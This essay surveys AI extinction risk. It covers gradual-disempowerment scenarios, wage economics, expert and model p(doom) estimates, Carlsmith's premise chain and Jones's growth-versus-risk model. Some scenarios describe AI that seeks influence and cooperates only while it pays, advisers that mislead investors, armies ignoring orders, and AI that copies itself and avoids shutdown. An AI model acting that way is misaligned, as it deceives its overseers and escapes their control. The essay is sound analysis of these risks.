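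## Could humanity die out without a takeover?

Some researchers think people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. In their scenarios, people hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, usually for good reasons, and find out too late that they can't take them back. Most of these scenarios are accumulative in Kasirzadeh's sense, and most end in disempowerment. These researchers say much less about how everyone would die.

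### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano described an early version of this scenario in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts by observing that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. An AI can learn to win a person's vote by testing thousands of messages, but it can't learn this way to help that person work out whom to vote for, because nobody can quickly measure whether it succeeded. For similar reasons, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime.

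More powerful AI would give society much more of whatever it measures. For a while, people would notice bad results and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complicated for people to correct, and they would leave the corrections to other AI systems, which would also pursue something measurable. Companies would profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would keep complaints down by hiding their failures. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while AI advisers persuaded them that their money was having the effects they wanted.

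People really would get richer for a while, so experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". It resembles the scenario in which an AI produces food until there is no water left, but on the scale of a whole society.

He also describes an ending with a "bang". Training might produce AI systems that seek influence and, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, cooperate only as long as it benefits them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might make a few automated systems fail, and the disruption would make others fail. Society would depend on these systems too heavily to recover, and the influence-seeking ones would have more to gain from controlling what was left than from cooperating. In a quieter version, generals might give an order and find that their automated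 army ignores it.

Christiano expects a lot of destruction from the bang, but he doesn't claim that either ending would kill everyone.

### Companies that run without people

Critch and Russell's story of the *production web* comes closer to extinction. In it, software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends profitable decisions, and managers discover that it can do almost all of their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do nearly any job faster and more cheaply than people. Living standards rise, and some people who lose their jobs get enough severance pay to retire. Companies that keep human staff can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.

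The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because people negotiate slowly. Builders, power suppliers, hauliers and robot factories eventually supply each other with everything they need and no longer require human workers or customers. They pursue a mix of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating human executives. Even their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everybody agrees that they don't, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air begin to run out. Humanity then either shuts the companies down and endures decades of hardship, fights a war against them, or dies before it can organise a defence.

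Critch and Russell compare the production web to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle to regulate. But oil companies have human owners and customers, who would die along with everyone else if humanity went extinct. The production web could cause extinction only if its companies could ignore their owners too, and Critch and Russell say little about how the shareholders would lose control.

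Critch and Tsimerman fill this gap by giving the machines rights. In their story of unintended extinction, household robots become common from 2027, and many owners come to see them as friends. Campaigners argue that the robots are slaves, and so do many of the robots, because their makers trained them to. Some countries give robots the same legal rights as people and ban ownership of the most intelligent ones. Robots soon do most of the work, buy most of the goods and make up most of the electorate.

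Covering a field with solar panels then becomes more profitable than growing food on it, and farming disappears from one region after another. People protest, but they have neither the money nor the votes to change anything, and most starve within a few years of farming ending. This timetable is hard to believe, but the reasoning would be the same if the process took two centuries.

### Why institutions serve people

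*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of how this could happen. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't function without them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence in the economy, the state and culture.

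Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did all the work, most people would have no wages, and companies would have less reason to make what those people wanted.

States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has reason to keep the population fairly healthy and educated, and has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and used robots as police would have much less to fear from a strike or a revolt.

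Culture has depended on people to spread it, so ideas that killed their followers or stopped them from working tended to die out. If AI systems produced most of the world's news, entertainment and conversation, harmful ideas could keep spreading even as they ruined the people who believed them.

If people lost influence in one area, they would be more likely to lose it in the others. AI-run companies could pay for lobbying, governments that relied on those companies could relax the rules, and people who spent their days with AI companions might see nothing wrong with either. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit sums up the argument by saying that civilisation serves human interests mostly because humans are useful to it. This scenario could happen even if every AI did what its operator asked, because the operators would be companies and ministries that no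 longer needed people.

Usefulness can't be the only reason states support people, because rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too disabled to work. But many of those people vote, and workers expect to grow old themselves, so this spending is weak evidence about how a state would treat a population in which nobody was useful.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions today serve people well enough for public pressure to correct their mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, remedies that rely on public pressure may fail from the start.

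### Can people starve in a rich economy?

People can get richer while their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy's income is 100, all of it goes to people, and enough food for everyone costs 10. AI then makes the economy 100 times as large, but people's share of income falls to 5%. Whether they can still buy enough food depends on its price. The figures below measure everything in manufactured goods.

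| | Total income | People's share | People's income | Cost of enough food | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After AI, food still cheap | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| After AI, machines compete for land | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 600 | −100 |

In the second case, people are five times as rich as before, but in the third they earn just as much and can't afford food.

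Wages can also rise while workers' share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) uses data from twelve industrialised countries to estimate that more automation would reduce that share but raise average wages. This is encouraging about the next steps in automation, but it is weak evidence about an economy in which machines can do every job.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (2017), the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz model an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers, so an extra machine lowers wages just as an extra worker would. The owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. If investors then add capital as fast as the number of machines grows, wages can return to their old level. But if production also needs land, which is fixed in supply, wages eventually fall.

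Matthew Barnett shows this with a standard equation in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). Output *Y* depends on technology *A*, labour *L*, capital *K* and land *W*:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^a × *K*^b × *W*^c, where a + b + c = 1.

In a competitive market, this makes the wage a*Y*/*L* and the rent on a unit of land c*Y*/*W*. If c is 0.1, and machines multiply the supply of labour by 1,000 while capital grows just as fast, output rises about 500-fold. The wage falls by half and rent rises 500-fold, so a day's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology would raise wages and rents in the same proportion, so it could restore the wage in manufactured goods without making land any more affordable. Workers would need ways to grow food on far less land.

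Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. Even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, which is surely impossible. Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years.

Wages have been stuck near subsistence before. In 1798, the economist Thomas Malthus described how population growth pushed them down. They couldn't stay below subsistence, because workers died and labour became scarce again. Machines that could replace workers would remove this floor, because labour would no longer become scarce when workers died. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds that wages would converge on the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a computer could do an accountant's job for a dollar a day, few companies would pay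 an accountant much more than that.

Labour income can survive even as the jobs that need people disappear, if AI makes the remaining human work productive enough or capital grows fast enough. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives a condition for when labour income would collapse.

People could survive even if wages fell to zero. Barnett doesn't predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In the third row of the table, another 1% of the economy's income would be enough to pay for the missing food. People who owned enough farmland could eat what it grew, whatever food cost. Low wages would be deadly only for people who owned too little, received too little from others and couldn't change the rules.

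### What would have to fail?

Disempowerment could therefore lead to mass starvation only if property rights, redistribution, voting and honest advice from AI all failed to protect people at the same time. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), doubts that they would all fail unless AI was misaligned.

Davidson points out that if AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Owners don't have to understand a business to profit from it. As a LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* observed, shareholders already know little about what their companies do. Guive Assadi goes further in an episode of the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). He thinks that even AI systems with their own property would respect human property, because taking it could disrupt the capital markets they relied on. People could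 then live entirely off what they owned.

Kulveit replies in a 2026 essay, *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, that economists take property rights for granted. A property right is often just an entry in a database, and it has value only if a state can and will enforce it. This dependence on the state is also a serious problem for Assadi's argument, because governments have seized the property of minorities without destroying the markets everyone else used. Kulveit adds that AI systems might own capital and spend money on their own goals, so the economy could boom without producing anything for people.

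Secure property rights would also not help people who own nothing. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to increase inequality without limit and leave the heirs of today's most patient investors owning galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz replies that their forecast assumes that property claims will hold forever and that people will still invest sensibly among far more capable minds. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) note that people with few savings might be unable to support themselves, and compare ways to share the gains.

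Davidson thinks governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50%. They could also give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody depended on next year's budget for food. The tax system would have to change first, because it relies heavily on wages, as Korinek pointed out in the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Kulveit objects, in a comment on Davidson's notes, that people would depend more on the state just when the state needed them less. Davidson answers that property and taxes already depend completely on the state.

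The two also disagree about whether people with formal power would keep it. Kulveit notes that British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, as they did in the Middle Ages, but the king no longer has much say in how much they collect or how it is spent. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives the example of the English aristocracy, which had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but missed out on most of the wealth it created.

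Another reader objected that kings did not lose power gradually and peacefully. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, a later revolution overthrew James II, and their successors gave way partly because they knew this history. That looks more like a violent takeover followed by surrenders elsewhere. The objection is weaker for the aristocracy, which lost much of its position without a revolution. But the British royal family survived its loss of power and still lives in palaces, so neither example is a good model for extinction.

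Davidson expects a handful of political leaders and AI company bosses to stay in charge even if everyone else loses influence. If AI were well aligned, they could ask it where their policies were leading and get a truthful answer, and they would be few enough to agree on a change of course. He guesses that aligned AI disempowering *all* humans is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

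To test this view, Davidson tried to construct the best case against it. Customers might prefer AI that flattered them, companies might stop selling AI that criticised them, and governments might want advice that justified competing harder. Davidson thinks human extinction might require decades of cultural change in which many people came to believe that AI deserved to replace humanity. He found the case more convincing than he had expected but still thought this outcome unlikely. Kulveit is less confident that people would resist such ideas. Parents can change what a five-year-old wants just by explaining things or offering new experiences, and AI might be able to do the same to adults.

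The gradual scenarios also seem to need AI that is only moderately misaligned. Davidson argues that moderate misalignment may not last. If AI systems were mostly honest and helpful, people could use millions of them to make their successors better. If the systems secretly sabotaged that work, they would be seeking power, and the danger would be an ordinary takeover. Moderate misalignment could last if alignment got harder as AI became more capable, which Davidson accepts is possible.

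*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises the gradual scenarios on sociological grounds. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe many ways one problem can make another worse, but none where a problem provokes people to fight back. In reality, people organise, form rival movements and sometimes reject a technology because others are pressing it on them. Christiano anticipated some of this, but expected popular movements to be badly directed. Gradual change would give people longer to respond, but Critch and Russell think it could also make it hard for them to agree on when to act.

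If Jedlička is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but the future isn't much safer, because he expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict. His criticism also implies that the starvation stories involve an AI takeover, even if it begins with contracts and elections. Hungry people who could see fields of solar panels would try to take them back, so machines would have to stop them by force, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's story.

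### Could people simply stop having children?

Korinek and Stiglitz describe how the human population could shrink without violence or famine. In their scenario, people can't own advanced AI systems, which live for their own purposes and compete with humans for resources. AI gets cheaper to make every few years, while human biology hardly changes. At first, people benefit from everything the AI systems produce. But as the systems multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. People then have too few children to maintain the population, because they decide they can't afford more or can't give them the space, education and prospects they want.

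Extinction through low birth rates would be slow. If every generation was half the size of the one before, eight billion people would fall below a thousand after 23 generations, or about 700 years. Some families and religious groups would probably keep having many children, and their descendants would make up a growing share of the population. Low birth rates would therefore be unlikely to cause extinction unless land became too expensive even for people determined to raise a family.

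Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a safeguard they call a human "reservation". People already own much of the world's scarce land, and its rising price would not hurt them if they kept it and used it themselves. The law would have to forbid them to sell it to AI systems. Many would be tempted to sell, because AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it, and because people may be less patient than AI systems. Since energy gets used up, people would need a permanent right to a regular supply of it, or an income that rose with its price. A government would still have to be willing to enforce these rights against the world's richest buyers.

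## How likely do experts and forecasters think extinction is?

Published estimates of the risk from AI range from less than 0.01% (LeCun in 2024) to more than 99.9% (Yampolskiy), and most include outcomes other than extinction. People in the field call such an estimate a *p(doom)*, for "probability of doom", but Axios points out that they don't all mean the same outcome by "doom".

### AI researchers

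In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

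The mean is three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median shows what a typical researcher believes, but someone who thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

Other respondents got different versions of the question. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean to 14.4%. Asking about catastrophe caused by humans' inability to control AI raised the median to 10%. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause a catastrophe. Respondents probably gave a higher number because the wording brought a particular story to mind. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes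 that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

These answers are three years old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

A newer survey of 272 experts, from late 2025, used a much lower threshold than extinction. It defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year), or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts considered 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them.

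### Forecasting tournaments

Researchers know a lot about AI but may be poor forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, therefore held a tournament from June to October 2022 that brought experts together with *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events over a few months or years. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the tournament, in which 169 participants argued in teams and could win money for accuracy and persuasion.

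Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The middle 90% of individual answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer together, but it didn't.

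The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

The forecasts depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks. In the second scenario, they attribute about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

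None of the 2026 figures is for extinction, but the 2022 tournament's figures allow a rough estimate. Its AI experts gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe on this scale and a 3% chance of extinction, while its superforecasters gave about 2% and 0.38%. Extinction therefore made up between a sixth and a quarter of the catastrophe risk. If the same share applied to the new panel's 5%, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be about 1%.

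### Asking the AI systems

In July 2026 an AI system matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, and in September the institute began publishing forecasts of catastrophe from four leading models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice the human experts' estimates. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

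Forecasters who predict elections and prices well may not be as good at predicting the risk of extinction. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an open problem how quickly AI forecasters become less accurate as questions become less like the ones used to test them.

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question the AI researchers had answered, five times at each available level of reasoning. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

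The agreement among models is weak evidence that 10% is right, because models learn from similar text, including news about these surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned polls, experts or forecasters. Two findings are harder to explain as repetition of that text. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. Longer reasoning raised the upper end of models' plausible ranges but barely changed their best estimates.

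### People who work on the risk

People who work on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only summit on the subject estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and all of them fell between 5% and 95%. The question didn't mention AI, so the figures also cover other causes. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

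In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at 1 in 10, more than half of the 1 in 6 he gave for all causes. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance for AI could range from about 3% to 30%.

Several people from AI companies gave high estimates of extinction risk in September and October 2026. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute, gave about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated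 slowdown (Klainerman, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's estimate would be a hazard rate of more than 1% a year. The four AI forecasters put the chance of even a much smaller catastrophe in the next 12 months at a hundredth of that. But Hubinger considers existing models a low risk, so he presumably expects most of the danger later in the decade.

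| Who | When | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | median 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | none | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, standing panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | median 5% |
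| Four AI forecasters | 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | median 12.3% |
| 241 language models | 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | none | median 10% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, any cause | 2100 | median 25%, mean 34% |

### Carlsmith's chain

Most of these people gave a single number. Carlsmith instead estimated the probability of each of the six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results.

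| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans, understands power and has advanced skills | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
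| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | about 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the total from 5% to more than 10%, but neither figure is a probability of extinction. If everyone died in a quarter of takeovers, as Greenblatt estimates, the original 5% would imply a little over a 1% chance of extinction.

As with Cappelen and colleagues' layers of protection, modest disagreements about each step compound. Raising the first five figures to 80%, 90%, 60%, 80% and 60% brings the overall probability to about 20%.

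A forecaster's estimate also depends on whether they break disaster or survival into steps. Suppose that humanity needs six things to go right to survive, each with an 80% chance if the earlier ones have gone right. Its chance of survival is then only 26%. Forecasters will tend to find whichever outcome they break into steps unlikely, so two equally careful forecasters can reach opposite conclusions.

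Such a chain can rest on a false assumption that nobody assigned a probability. Carlsmith's premises leave out the gradual scenarios, in which no AI needs to seek power. Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that catastrophe doesn't require all six premises, and that the risk in that case is 30%. The total is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, double the original 5%. The original estimate could also be too high. If catastrophe requires a seventh condition that nobody listed, with a 50% chance of being true, the risk is only 2.5%.

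### Why the numbers differ

A person's p(doom) depends on which outcome counts as doom. In 2023 Christiano gave a 22% chance of AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then. Newspapers reported a 50% chance of "doom". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

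Estimates often change meaning as people repeat them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which the Forecasting Research Institute reported as a 25% chance of human extinction. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade but then describes it as a risk by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its standing panel, it described answers about how panellists would later judge the speed of AI progress as the probability of each speed. It corrected its report after readers complained.

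Estimates also depend heavily on the deadline. The standing panel's experts put the risk by 2100 at 17 times the risk by 2030. An estimate without a deadline, like Irving's, could be compatible with a much lower estimate for the next ten years.

Estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people at a Harvard event on the subject almost the same question that the AI researchers were asked. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. The slightly different wording and the improvement in AI in the meantime may explain some of the gap, but people who aren't worried about extinction are also less likely to spend an evening hearing about it. The same selection applies to the summit's attendees, most of whom had made careers of reducing the risk.

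The researchers who completed AI Impacts' long questionnaire about the future of AI may also be unusual, since only about 15% of those contacted did so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a charitable movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. That connection could be a reason to check the questions and the sample for bias, but it doesn't show whether the answers are too high or too low.

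Finally, people disagree about how powerful AI will become. The tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk when they assumed that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their low estimate therefore came partly from doubt about AI progress. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did over the 18 months to October 2026. Both groups have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The superforecasters' 2022 estimate of 0.38% is probably too low even by their own reasoning, though underestimating the speed of AI progress doesn't mean they are wrong about what AI will do.

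### Can discussion settle the disagreement?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagree about the risk, with 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. For eight weeks the two groups read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

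Neither group changed its forecasts much. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would discover that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But learning the answer to a question like this would on average close only about 1 percentage point of the 20-point gap. So people may watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as they do now.

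The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about whether the danger comes this century. The sceptics expected slower change and more time to respond, which makes their errors about recent AI progress more relevant.

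Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with the arguments. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. The superforecasters in the 2023 study stayed sceptical after spending weeks on the arguments, so unfamiliarity can't be the only reason for scepticism.

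Different values don't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. Koçak and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of opposing arguments from podcast interviews and found that speakers on existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. Evidence could in principle settle these differences, though some of it might arrive too late to be useful.

### Do the numbers carry any information?

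Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%, but he told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains why it is hard to do better than guess. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, made forecasts testable by defining the event exactly, setting a deadline and waiting. A correct forecast of extinction can't be scored this way because nobody would be alive to score it.

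We also learn little from surviving. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should still think there is a 47% chance that the risk was 10%, because a catastrophe with a 10% chance of happening usually doesn't happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases to count and no theory precise enough to calculate from, so they have to rely on personal judgement, and expressing it as a percentage makes it look like a measurement.

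Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, strongly disagrees with them about the danger but has some sympathy for the principle. Scientific rules of evidence are slow because people with different biases need a way to agree. But Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet in 1896, and Cotra reckons scientific consensus took about another eighty years. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, a government that waits that long for agreement will have made its decision by default.

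Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger disasters from smaller ones, which the standing panel also forecasts. The panel's median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. By then we will be able to see whose forecasts of ordinary AI accidents were accurate. That record would be useful but limited, because someone who forecast every power cut and cyberattack correctly could still be wrong about a superintelligence.

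Harford doubts that swapping p(doom)s is a good way to start a conversation about what to do. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would use mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government can't work out from a p(doom) of 10% whether to guard laboratories, restrict chips or test models for deception.

The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate, even a bad one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody can know an objective probability of doom but considers experts' subjective estimates important for setting priorities. A government that gives no number still acts as if the risk were high enough, or too low, to justify a given precaution. If the precaution is justified at any extinction risk above 0.1%, both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% support it. If it is justified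 only above 2%, the decision depends on which estimate is right. In the 2022 tournament, both groups wanted to give AI priority for extra resources despite their eightfold disagreement about the risk. Economists have tried to work out how high the risk must be to justify precautions.

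## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

AI might make everyone far richer, but it might also kill everyone. To decide whether the risk is worth taking, economists need to measure lives and income in the same unit. They already have methods for this, because governments have to decide how much to spend on safer roads and new medicines.

Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University, applied these methods to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He drew on Sherwin Rosen's 1988 paper on the value of longer life expectancy, his own 2007 work with Robert Hall on health spending, and Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's 2015 and 2020 papers on the value of averting catastrophes.

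### What is a year of life worth?

The *value of a statistical life* is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Jones uses $10 million for a 40-year-old American with about 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

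A year of life can be worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the last dollars people spend matter much less to them than the first. People who pay for safety give up things like a nicer car rather than food.

Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which converts consumption *c* into wellbeing. The standard one is

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1.

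Risk aversion, γ, is how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Jones gives death a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes life better than death. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*),

where *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing per unit from a little more consumption. If today's average consumption is 1 and *v*(1) is 6, then *ū* has to be 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. The table shows how much wellbeing people then get from being richer.

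| Consumption | Wellbeing, γ = 1 | Wellbeing, γ = 2 | Wellbeing, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 times as much | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 times as much | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 55 times as much | 10.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | infinite | 7.0 | 6.5 |

When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, so wellbeing can't exceed *ū* however much people consume. Most of Jones's results follow from this bound. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for the average American today.

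The last tool is *discounting*, which gives less weight to wellbeing the later it comes. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a constant level of wellbeing that lasts forever is worth 50 times as much as one year of it.

### How long should the AI run?

In the first model, a social planner decides how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability exp(−δ*T*), and the survivors consume exp(*gT*) times as much as before, forever. With *N* people and a discount rate ρ,

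expected welfare = exp(−δ*T*) × (*N*/ρ) × *u*(exp(*gT*)).

Suppose the planner considers one more year of AI. The cost is a chance δ of losing every future year of life, each worth *v*(*c*) years of consumption. The benefit is that consumption is higher by *g* in every future year. The planner should therefore continue as long as δ × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, and stop when

*v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

The population and the discount rate cancel out, because they multiply the cost and the benefit equally.

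Jones's 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, assumes 10% annual growth with AI and a 1% annual risk of extinction. At today's incomes, the risk from another year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%, so a social planner would continue using AI. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

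How soon that happens depends on γ. With γ = 1, *v*(*c*) is 6 + log *c*, which reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ = 2, *v*(*c*) is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%.

| γ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

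American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The planner with γ = 1 accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction for a much larger improvement than that.

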